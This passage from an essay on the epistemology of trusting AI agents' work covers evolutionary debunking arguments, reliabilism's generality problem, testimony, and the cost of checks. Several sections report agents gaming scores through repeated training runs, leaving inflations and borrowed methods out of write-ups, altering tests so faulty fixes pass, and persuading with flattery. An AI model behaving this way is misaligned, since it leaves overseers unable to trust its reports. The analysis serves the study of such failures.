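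They also find a statistical mistake in the step from "selection acts only on behaviour" to "selection doesn't favour true beliefs". A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, even though it may add nothing for someone who already knows a storm is coming. Similarly, suppose half the creatures in a population have mostly true beliefs, and 80% of them behave in ways that keep them alive, compared with 20% of the others. If only the creatures that behave this way survive, 80% of the survivors will have mostly true beliefs, even though selection acted only on behaviour.

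The same reasoning applies to next-token training. Two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever they represent internally. But a model that represents the facts may be more likely to arrive at good probabilities.

Fitelson and Sober also object that a low probability of R given N&E doesn't oblige anyone to give up R, because people may have other grounds for believing it. Someone who draws the seven of diamonds from a pack has seen an event with a probability of 1 in 52, but needn't conclude that something is wrong with the pack.

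### What a test can settle

Plantinga compares human faculties to a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of the instruments unreliable. A buyer who learned this, and had no other information about the temperature, would have no reason to believe a reading of 30 degrees. The training argument treats an agent's report much like that reading.

But the buyer can check the thermometer against another one. Plantinga argues that people can't check all their own faculties at once. A person who had her mind tested in a laboratory would have to rely on that mind to read the results. Fitelson and Sober agree that nobody can answer a doubt this general, because no evidence is left once every observation and every rule of inference is in question. They add that believers in God can't answer it either.

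Doubt about an agent is much less general than the doubt in Plantinga's argument, because a critic can distrust models without distrusting everything. A developer can place an order for exactly $50 and see what the shop charges, using eyes and arithmetic that the agent's training did not produce. The training argument therefore avoids the circularity in Plantinga's, and people can answer it with tests.

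### Street on moral belief

Street (2006) makes a narrower argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against the view that some things are good or bad, or right or wrong, independently of what anyone values. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value, such as the survival of their children. She asks what this influence had to do with any such independent truths.

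Street argues that if evolution shaped people's values independently of what is actually valuable, those values could be right only by luck. She compares people in this position to sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides carry them. She argues that reflection wouldn't solve the problem, because people can assess some of their values only by relying on others, which evolution also influenced.

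A defender of independent moral truths could reply that ancestors who grasped them left more descendants. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who judged that they should care for their children did care for them, so more of the children survived. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the judgement was true. Street concludes that moral truth depends on people's attitudes, not that moral judgements are mostly false.

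*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common parity objection to Street's argument. The objection is that if her argument works, it also seems to show that what people have reason to believe depends on their attitudes, which many philosophers find incredible.

Street doesn't extend her argument to fires and predators. A creature that failed to notice a fire might burn to death, so the facts about fires helped determine which creatures survived. Most animals, though, had nothing to gain from detecting the lowest-frequency radio waves. So for any subject, we should ask whether the facts affected the process that shaped the beliefs about it.

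### Survival and prediction compared

The standard reply to evolutionary doubts about human thinking is that true beliefs often aid survival. A similar reply to the training argument is that tracking the truth often helps a model predict text. This reply is weaker than the evolutionary one in one way and stronger in two others.

Training puts less pressure on a language model to be accurate than the world puts on humans, because facts reach the model through writers. A tiger is dangerous to anyone who thinks it is harmless, even if all the neighbours agree. But if most writers named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model would reduce its loss by doing the same.

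Next-token prediction has an advantage over natural selection because it covers many more subjects. Natural selection put little pressure on anyone to be right about theoretical physics. Fitelson and Sober say that evolution should lead us to expect people to be more reliable about practical matters than about philosophy, theology or theoretical science, though a rule of inference that helps someone avoid tigers may also work in quantum physics. A language model's training text includes a great deal of physics, and predicting that text well can require knowing some physics.

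Next-token training also penalizes overestimates of danger, which natural selection may not do. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and ignoring a real tiger is as harmful as losing 1,000 units. The animal should run whenever the chance of a tiger is above about 0.1%. If the real chance is 1%, an animal that is always certain of a tiger does as well as one that estimates the chance correctly, because both run every time. But if a tiger appears in 1% of passages that begin with a rustle, a model that always gives "tiger" a probability near 1 will have a much higher loss than one that gives it a probability of 1%.

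Neither reply justifies trust across all subjects. Fitelson and Sober suggest replacing the claim that human faculties are reliable with separate claims about each subject, which is sensible for models too. Natural selection is only part of the reason people can now be trusted about physics. They also built instruments, repeated one another's experiments and wrote down the results. The text that models learn from includes much of this record, along with the mistakes.

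### Whether brains learn by predicting

Alexander's closer comparison, unlike the one with evolution, depends on a theory of how the brain works, called predictive processing. As *The predictive processing embodied in brain conditions* describes it, higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower ones. The lower areas send back prediction errors, the differences between what the brain expected and what the senses detected, and the brain revises its expectations. For example, someone who expects another stair at the bottom of a staircase and puts a foot down hard on the floor experiences a prediction error.

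Some evidence supports the theory. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* reports that visual areas respond less strongly to an expected sight than to the same sight when it is unexpected. Researchers have often interpreted the weaker response as a smaller prediction error. It is less clear how brains might compute such errors. According to *Desegregation of neuronal predictive processing*, the hypothesis that one type of circuit computes them throughout the cortex faces several problems. One is that experiments usually train animals on a single association, whereas natural associations are far more complex and depend on context.

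Goldstein, Zada and colleagues made the most direct comparison with language models in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). They recorded electrical activity in the brains of people listening to a story. They represented each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and used it to estimate brain activity around the time the person heard the word. The estimates were better than chance up to two seconds before the word began, and better still when the word was easy to predict. This seemed to show that the brain was preparing for words it hadn't yet heard.

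Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found the same two effects in magnetic recordings of other people's brains. They then replaced the brain data with something that can't predict anything, such as the sound of the speech, and repeated the analysis. Both effects appeared again, except in one dataset with less natural speech, where only the first appeared for the sound.

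This happens because neighbouring words carry information about each other. If the current word is "Holmes", the previous one was probably "Sherlock", so the embedding for "Holmes" helps estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock". This works even if the brain never anticipates "Holmes". Earlier researchers had tried to rule this out by removing repeated pairs of words, or by subtracting from each embedding whatever the neighbouring words could explain. Schönmann and colleagues showed that neither correction is enough.

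Their result removes a piece of evidence that brains predict words, but it doesn't show that brains don't predict them. People also read predictable words faster, but even that may only mean that such words are easier to fit into a sentence once they appear. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the new study, Antonello (2026) points out that this whole method is correlational and calls for experiments that intervene.

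An earlier paper by Antonello and Huth, *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offers another explanation of why language models match brain activity well. To predict words well, a model has to capture parts of speech, topics and which words refer to the same thing. A brain that understands language has to capture these too, however it learned them.

Alexander therefore states too confidently that brains learn by predicting, which is a serious theory but not an established fact. Even if the theory is right, brains and language models learn differently. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, whereas a model in pretraining can't influence the text it receives.

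### Errors that people and models share

People also sometimes substitute something plausible for something true. In one standard memory experiment, participants study a list of related words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many later report confidently that the list included "sleep", which it did not. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare this to hallucinations in which a model presents a closely associated falsehood as fact. The comparison doesn't cover every hallucination. For example, a wrong birthday may be no more closely associated with the person than the right one.

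Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues also discuss the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often did the same. The researchers think models get altered versions of the surgeon riddle wrong for a similar reason, because the question resembles a familiar one closely enough to trigger the usual answer.

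People also tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable. Many accept the argument that every bird has a beak, penguins have beaks, and therefore penguins are birds. The same reasoning would show that octopuses are birds, since octopuses have beaks. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, which reasoned more accurately when the logical answer was also the believable one. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacies unless the prompt asked for criticism.

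People are also poor at explaining their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers were almost four times as likely to pick the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with common ideas about why people do things, not by observing their own thinking. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one method to add numbers but described a different one, the method taught in schools.

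Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call such parallels suggestive but don't claim that these settle whether models reason. The parallels are even weaker evidence about whether to trust models, because two systems can make the same kind of mistake at very different rates.

Errors that people and models share can even be a reason for more caution, because human reviewers are less likely to catch them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its edits and a reviewer misses 20% of those mistakes. Then 2% of all edits get through review with a mistake. If the mistakes also look right to people and the reviewer misses 60% of them, the figure rises to 6%. The reviewer at Trail of Bits who at first accepted a false explanation of a crash had written the function wrongly identified as the cause.

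### Senses, text and tools

A critic who wants to distrust models but not people still has to name a difference between them. One candidate is that people perceive the world, while models learn from what people have written about it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* makes the related point that human reasoning rests on an understanding of causes and physical things. In its example, a model follows "smoke" with "fire" because the words often occur together in its training text.

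People, like language models, depend heavily on what others tell them. Nobody remembers being born, so people know their own birthdays only from relatives and documents. The way a model learned that fire causes smoke doesn't settle whether it can use the connection correctly in a new case, such as working out which of two fires started first, so researchers have to test for that ability.

Tools remove part of this difference. When the agent in the delivery example runs the tests, its next input depends on the code itself, not on what anyone has written about similar code. It can also investigate causes by changing one line and running the tests again. The difference remains for anything the agent's tools can't check. An agent with access only to the shop's code can't find out whether the warehouse has run out of boxes, though an employee could go and look.

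### Paying for mistakes

A person who touches a hot stove gets burnt, and an engineer whose bridge collapses may lose her career. A model that makes a bad edit suffers no such consequence, and its weights stay the same afterwards. Giving it tools lets its mistakes do more harm to others, but the model still doesn't suffer for them.

Reinforcement learning does, in a sense, penalise mistakes, by making failed attempts less probable. The difference between models and people is therefore partly one of degree, and depends on which failures developers choose to penalise. People also often face no consequences for their mistakes, as when a stranger gives a tourist wrong directions and never hears about it.

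Facing personal consequences for being wrong can also make people either more or less honest. An engineer who fears for her job has a reason to check her calculations, but also a reason to hide an error once she has made one. And a source can be reliable without facing any consequences, as a good thermometer is. A critic who relies on this difference between people and models therefore has to show that the lack of personal consequences makes models' outputs less accurate.

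### Checking and accountability

People can check what they believe before they act on it. A chatbot without tools can only reconsider what is already in its weights and input, but an agent can also open a file or search for a source. Agents may not use these means of checking well, however, and one experiment found that people did better.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and models play a game with four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the other three showed red half the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then had to say which one was different. Each press gave players information but no reward, so the researchers could measure separately how well players gathered evidence and how well they drew conclusions from it.

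People found the right button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best models. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8%. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions as well as people did or better, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press for evidence. More reasoning helped mainly with conclusions, reducing the success lost to poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the success lost to poor choices of evidence by only 3.0. This is one small game, and a software agent has more familiar ways to gather evidence. But it suggests that tools let models check things they otherwise couldn't, and that the remaining difference between models and people is how well they check.

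Tools do not make an agent accountable. An employee who reports that all tests pass can face questions later, and may lose her colleagues' confidence if she never ran them. An agent's session ends with its closing message. A company can accept responsibility for its agent's work, which gives customers someone to complain to and gives the company a reason to test the agent. The company is then more like an employer who answers for an apprentice. Neither the company's responsibility nor an employee's accountability makes a report true.

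Being able to question a source also helps less than it seems to, because a person can sincerely give the wrong reason for a choice, as the stocking experiment shows. A colleague's explanation is most useful when it includes something another person can check, such as the name of the failing test, and an agent's explanation can include that too.

### Familiar track records

People know from long experience of one another that a tired colleague makes more mistakes, and that someone who can write a program can almost certainly count to 29. Such expectations can fail badly with language models, as GPT-4's trouble counting the items in lists showed. A developer who treats an agent like a human programmer may therefore be careful about the wrong things.

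This is a reason for caution, but it concerns what people know about models rather than how models learn, and it weakens as people use models more. In some respects models already have better records than people. METR runs an agent six times on the same task, which nobody could do with an employee because the employee would remember the first attempt.

Tools don't remove this difference, and a new set of tools or a new version of the model can make an agent's past record less useful. A programmer who comes back from holiday has much the same strengths and weaknesses as before, but an update to an agent may replace all its weights overnight. A developer who has watched the old version make 200 repairs then has to find out how much of that experience still applies. If she has kept the original code and tests, she can give the new version the same 200 jobs and compare the results.

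## What makes it reasonable to trust an agent's output

A developer who tests a new version of an agent on the same 200 jobs as the old one gets a record of how often the new version succeeds. On a strict reading of premise 6, no such record is enough, because people should not trust any output without independently checking it. Philosophers have long argued about whether a good record can justify trust in something nobody has checked, though they usually discuss beliefs rather than work such as bug fixes.

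### Reliable processes

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who defended the view in 1979, noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and other ways of forming beliefs that people distrust often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't. On this view, a person can have a justified belief without knowing why the process works, just as few people who learn the temperature from a thermometer could explain how it works.

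If reliabilism is right, premise 6 is false as a general rule, because a developer is justified in believing an agent's report as long as such reports are reliably true. The agent's training then matters only through its effect on how often they are true.

Reliabilism faces a well-known difficulty called the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman (1998) explain with an everyday case in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The process seems obviously reliable. But reliability depends on what happens over many cases, and the events in Smith's eyes and brain happened once, so only a kind of process can be reliable. Those events were a case of seeing, of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and, because window glass is solid, of identifying a tree behind a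 solid barrier. People are good at judging maples by their leaves but very bad at identifying trees behind solid barriers. We can't use reliabilism to assess Smith's belief until someone specifies which kind counts.

### "Next-token prediction" as one description

The agent's report that it has fixed the delivery bug also belongs to many kinds of process at once.

| Description of the process | What else it covers |
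|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | GPT-3's biography of a mercenary leader, and a proof that Lean has checked |
| A coding agent's closing message | Messages from sessions in which the agent ran no tests |
| A closing message after the agent ran tests that it hadn't written | Similar repairs, large and small, in any programming language |
| This agent's message about this bug on this day | Nothing |

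The training argument uses the first description. It is accurate, but so are the others, and they have very different success rates.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for choosing a description. The choice has to follow a general rule, the rule has to group together beliefs that are about equally justified, and the description can't include the verdict, as "belief based on adequate evidence" does. They compare someone who breaks the first condition to a racing expert who says that "the suitable type of horse" wins and decides after each race what made the winner suitable. An enthusiast for agents who attributes every success to "careful work" and every failure to "a rushed session" also breaks the first condition.

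"Next-token prediction" meets the first condition, since it applies to every output in the same way, but it fails the second. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agent success rates ranging from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at one kind of coding. All of that work was next-token prediction, so a user can't tell from the description which success rate to expect.

Conee and Feldman doubt that any rule meets all three conditions, and they call the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak". Everyday categories are too broad. A quick glance, for example, can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Scientific categories overlap, since a single act of seeing is an electrochemical, an organic and a perceptual process.

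The generality problem is serious for a theory that has to give a verdict on every belief. A developer has an easier task, because she only needs an estimate good enough to act on. She can use whichever description best predicts success on jobs she didn't use to choose it. The problem is bigger for the training argument, which treats one description as decisive without giving a reason for choosing it.

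### Which cases to count

Even after choosing a description, someone has to decide which cases to include in the success rate. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, uses AI systems to argue that the range of cases should be small. He imagines a user who can't see an image and relies on a computer's statement that it contains a dog. On test images, such a system may be right more than 90% of the time. But many possible inputs are meaningless static, which it will often label as something anyway. It can also mislabel realistic photographs. In one experiment he cites, a system recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses, and took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Systems can also fail when circumstances change, as those that predicted demand for products did when the pandemic began and people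 suddenly bought face masks and hand gel.

He argues that people can get justified beliefs from such systems, although almost none of the systems is reliable over all possible inputs. The reliability that matters must therefore cover some smaller range, which he suggests limiting by the content of the belief and by how similar the input is to the actual one.

A supporter of premise 6 could reject the starting point and say that nobody gets a justified belief from such a system without a check. Buijsman replies that these systems often do better than people within a limited area, such as predicting the prices of the kinds of house they were trained on. It would also be odd to demand reliability over all possible inputs only from machines, since people trust their eyesight in daylight even though it fails in darkness and thick fog.

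Another objection is that Buijsman should narrow the process instead of the range, and speak of "believing this system about upright vehicles". He answers that the main proposed solutions to the generality problem don't allow this. They describe the process by the user's evidence, or by the words people would naturally use for it, and in both cases the process is believing what the system says. The dispute makes little difference to a developer, who would count the same cases either way.

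His proposal helps with the delivery bug but is hard to apply. Suppose the developer has watched 200 repairs, of which 190 succeeded. In 12 of the 200, the faulty rule appeared in more than one place in the code, and only 5 of those repairs worked. The success rate is 95% overall, 98% for the other 188 repairs and 42% for those 12. Her belief is that a bug is fixed, so the relevant cases must be repairs, but it is harder to judge which repairs are similar to this one. The delivery bug looks like any other one-character error, but if the checkout page has its own copy of the rule, the relevant cases are the 12. A developer who doesn't know about the copy will use the wrong rate without having been careless.

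Narrowing the range of cases also leaves less evidence. With 5 successes in 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%. If she narrowed the range to this one repair, the rate would be either 0% or 100%, and she needed the record to find out which.

People may not notice when they are using a model outside the range of cases where it is reliable. Buijsman cites research in which users who knew little about AI relied on a house-price model more for unfamiliar kinds of house, where it did worse.

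### Trusting an instrument and trusting a speaker

When a colleague says that she has fixed a bug and all the tests pass, she provides evidence, as a thermometer does, but she also takes responsibility for what she says. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for learning from what other people say, and many of them think that this responsibility is part of what makes it reasonable to believe a speaker.

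Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that a language model has learned from an enormous amount of testimony, in which people took responsibility for what they said, but takes no responsibility for its own statements. An agent's "I've fixed it" is therefore worded like an assurance, but nobody gives one unless a person or a company adopts the statement. A developer who believes it because it sounds like a colleague's word is relying on an assurance that nobody has given. It can be reasonable, though, to believe it because such messages have been true in 95% of similar sessions, as she might believe an instrument reading.

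In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that everyone depends on testimony, since nobody has time to master every subject. They propose that a trustworthy agent needs demonstrable competence, falsifiability (other people can show when its claims are wrong) and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. People also ask for competence in a good instrument, but virtue is closer to what they expect of an honest speaker. On the paper's view, an agent's outputs can be justified as long as it reliably tracks the truth, even if it doesn't understand anything.

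The comparison with instruments is limited because an agent can argue for its output. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The model responded with more persuasion, including flattery, and tried more techniques the harder they pushed. A developer who questions a repair and gets a fluent defence of it learns very little unless the defence includes something she can check.

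Trusting a reliable source can also weaken people's understanding, even when the source makes no errors. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reliabilist justification from reflective justification, which requires a grasp of why something is true. He argues that language models provide only reliabilist justification, and worries that people who get used to reliable answers will stop working out the reasons for themselves. A developer who has accepted fifty correct repairs may know that her shop's code works without knowing how, and will be slow to find the fault when the next repair fails. This is a good reason to read some of the agent's work, but it isn't evidence that the work is wrong.

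### Inherited support and live correction

A track record shows how often an agent succeeds, but not why it does well on some jobs and badly on others. Reynolds attributes much of this variation to the paths by which facts can affect the agent's output.

Correction can improve an agent's output in two ways. First, a model inherits some of the benefit of people's past corrections through its training text. From training alone, it can produce `>=` for the rule "$50 or more". But if the shop's owner raised the limit to $60 this morning, the weights can't reflect that. The second way is live correction, in which a new error can be detected and repaired during the task. An agent that opens the shop's current price rules can find the new limit.

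The strength of the inherited support depends on what the earlier corrections were meant to improve. Propagandists revise their texts to make them more persuasive, so a model trained on propaganda inherits corrections that had nothing to do with accuracy. Reynolds makes the same distinction within post-training. Training on checkable results can leave stronger support than training on human ratings, but only for what the checks covered, and the correction stops when training does. A model that learned arithmetic with a checker can still be wrong about today's sales figures.

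Live correction requires five things, and a single path has to provide all of them. The table applies them to the delivery bug.

| What live correction needs | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant fact reaches the agent | A test places an order for exactly $50 | No test uses the checkout page |
| The error can show up | The test fails | The testing program displays an old result |
| The check doesn't share the agent's mistake | The shop's programmers wrote the test earlier | The agent wrote the test after misreading the rule |
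| The signal is specific enough to act on | "Order of 50: expected 0, charged 5" | "Build failed" |
| The error leads to an improvement in time | The agent corrects the code before release | The agent mentions the failure and stops |

Agents have failed at the last of these in an experiment. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that spent six days on research questions taken from unpublished papers. The agents' own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the papers' authors later raised. The agents added caveats but carried on in the same direction, and the papers' authors rejected both results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient review tool and cited it in their final reports. Another review tool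 would probably have helped little, because the agents had already found many of the errors.

Reynolds predicts that a tool will help only with tasks that need what it supplies. The shop examples below are illustrations.

| Addition | What it supplies | Should help to find out | Shouldn't help much to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching records | Current documents | What the delivery rule now is | Whether the checkout page follows it |
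| Running code | Results from the program itself | Whether a $50 order is charged | Whether the owner wants the rule |
| Comparing several attempts | Agreement between them | Whether one attempt contains a slip | A fact that the model lacks |
| Image input | What something looks like | Whether the page displays a charge | How much a parcel weighs |
| Training on human ratings | What raters prefer | How to word a clear reply | Facts that the raters didn't check |

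An agent can also use a tool without getting useful information from it. A search may return an outdated record, half a record, or a passage that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The agent then seems to have consulted a source, although the source didn't help it answer.

Reynolds proposes a way to test these predictions. Researchers would give a system two sets of medical questions, one answerable from published guidelines and one that requires a measurement from the patient. Access to records should help mainly with the first set, and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If records helped equally with both, that would be evidence against his theory. But a simpler theory, that tools help by supplying relevant information, predicts the same pattern. Reynolds therefore wants a harder test, in which each theory has to predict the results of new combinations of tools and tasks.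 So far he has tried this method of comparing theories only on simulated data, which can't show that his theory holds for real agents.

If it does hold, it would also help with the generality problem, because people could describe a process by the sources and checks that affect the output, and settle on that description before they see the results. For example, they would describe a process as "answering from retrieved guidelines" instead of "answering medical questions", and they wouldn't expect its success rate to carry over to questions that need a blood test.

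### What a passed test adds

How much a check should raise a developer's confidence depends on how often wrong work passes it. Suppose 80% of an agent's fixes are right, and the shop's tests pass 98% of right fixes and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 fixes, 800 are right and 784 of those pass, while 200 are wrong and 40 of those pass. The probability that a fix is right, given that it passed, is

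$$\frac{0.80\times0.98}{0.80\times0.98+0.20\times0.20}=\frac{784}{824}\approx 95\%$$

Now suppose that the agent can alter the tests, and that wrong fixes pass 90% of the time as a result. Then 180 wrong fixes pass instead of 40, and the probability is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.98}{0.80\times0.98+0.20\times0.90}=\frac{784}{964}\approx 81\%$$

In the second case, 96% of all fixes pass instead of 82%, but a pass raises the developer's confidence by only one percentage point. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. It might misread the delivery rule, find that an existing test conflicts with its reading, and "correct" the test. If the developer runs the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit, a pass again makes her 95% confident in the fix.

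A further check helps to the extent that it finds errors the tests missed. Suppose the developer places a trial order after each fix that passes the tests, and this exposes 36 of the 40 remaining wrong fixes without rejecting any right ones. Then 784 of the 788 fixes she keeps are right, or 99.5%. If she asks the same agent to reread its change instead, it may repeat its original misreading and catch only 5 of the 40, in which case 96% of the fixes she keeps are right. Reynolds recommends measuring a checker's independence in much this way, by how often it repeats the error when the original output is wrong. Two models from different companies might still make the same mistakes, and a model that reviews its own work might catch its errors if it receives new information.

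Once a developer has measured these rates for similar repairs, the training objective has nothing to add.

### When a check is worth its cost

Axios points out that double-checking can use up the hours that AI tools save. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, d the share of errors that a check finds, L the loss avoided by finding an error in time, and k the cost of the check. If false alarms are rare, checking is worth its cost when

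$$p\,d\,L>k$$

Suppose a fix has passed tests that the agent couldn't alter, so p is 5%. The developer would find 60% of errors by reading the change, which takes 15 minutes and costs $30. The check is then worthwhile if an undetected error would cost more than $1,000. A small shop might lose $200 in goodwill before someone noticed a wrong delivery charge, so its developer could reasonably skip the check. The same error might cost a large retailer $20,000, and reading the change would prevent $600 in losses on average. If the agent could alter the tests, p would be 19%, and the check would be worthwhile for losses above about $260.

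The loss is usually larger when an action can't be undone or when later steps build on it, so checks are most valuable before the agent sends a message or changes a database. Each check also updates the estimate of p, a benefit the formula leaves out. Even a developer who would lose money by checking every small fix should check a random sample, or she won't notice when an update makes the agent worse.

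Following Premise 6 is therefore worth the money for some outputs but not for others. The same rule applies to a human programmer's work, with different values of p.

### The result and the report of it

An agent can produce a fix that works and still describe its work inaccurately, or produce one that fails and report the failure accurately. A mathematician can check a proof without reading the agent's commentary, but a developer who can't inspect a result directly has to rely on the agent's report.

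The research group Epoch AI found both poor results and misleading reports when it asked agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method of post-training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have learned it. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous assessment that ignored how much it slowed down training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

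Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's average, even if the method is worthless. The agents' reasoning showed that both had recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the agents' methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or that they came from earlier work.

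Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked every sentence might have found nothing false and still come away with the wrong idea. Comparing the write-ups with the agents' records exposed the problem by showing what had been left out. Newer models behaved similarly. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in its training text, and didn't disclose that it had done this.

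Next-token training may have taught the models what a confident research paper sounds like, but it doesn't obviously explain the reruns. Owen and Bye think the agents were probably exploiting the way the task was scored, though they can't tell how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Models are rewarded for high scores during post-training, so that is a more likely cause than next-token training.

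A developer can often avoid depending on the agent's report. In the delivery session, the harness can show her the line "12 passed" directly rather than rely on the model to repeat it. It can also list every command the agent ran and every file it changed. If the agent skipped the tests but claimed they passed, the list would contain no test run.

### Stated confidence

When a result is hard to check, relying on the model's stated confidence can be worse than guessing. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, gave four models 100 questions with known answers and 100 designed to provoke fabrication, for example about a syndrome with a made-up name. If someone picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the model had stated more confidence in the right one only 28% to 36% of the time, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The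 models were moderately confident when they were right and most confident in plausible inventions.

The four models, OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, were small and openly available, with 4 to 8 billion weights each. Half the questions were traps, a far higher share than most users ask. Mason and Anand blame the models' training to produce fluent text, but every model in the study had that training, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

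Their other measurements count against the training argument. They measured entropy, which is how widely the model spread its next-token probabilities as it wrote, and found that it separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones fairly well, with a score of 0.76 where 0.5 is chance. Without checks, 75.8% of the responses were right. Checking a fifth of them and replacing any fabrications with an admission of ignorance raised this to 82.8% when the responses to check were chosen by length, and to 86.7% when they were chosen by entropy. The next-token probabilities were a better guide to the truth than the model's statements about its confidence. But the probabilities were a poor guide for references to publications, because the models produced invented references more confidently than real ones. Users of many leading models also can't see these probabilities.

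Mason and Anand also prove that, under their assumptions, someone who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell honest answers from plausible fabrications. Adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. The proof assumes that checking a claim takes more resources than the person has. That may be true of a question about an obscure study, but running the shop's twelve tests takes seconds.

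More capable models may be better at stating their confidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models about 500 cases in each of three areas: whether patients had kidney disease, who was the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments had turned out. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They estimated a single degree of belief from a model's answers to some of the prompts and used it to predict the answers to the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The probabilities these models stated were fairly good measures of the belief behind their decisions. Weaker models were much less consistent.

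This is only partial evidence against Mason and Anand, because a model can act consistently on a false belief. If an agent says it is 90% sure the checkout page is correct and then recommends releasing it, the two outputs are consistent, but the page may still charge for delivery. To learn how often the agent is right when it says "90% sure", a developer would have to record its stated confidence for each repair and whether the repair worked. If 70 of 100 repairs the agent was "90% sure" of work, she can read "90% sure" as 70% until the next update.
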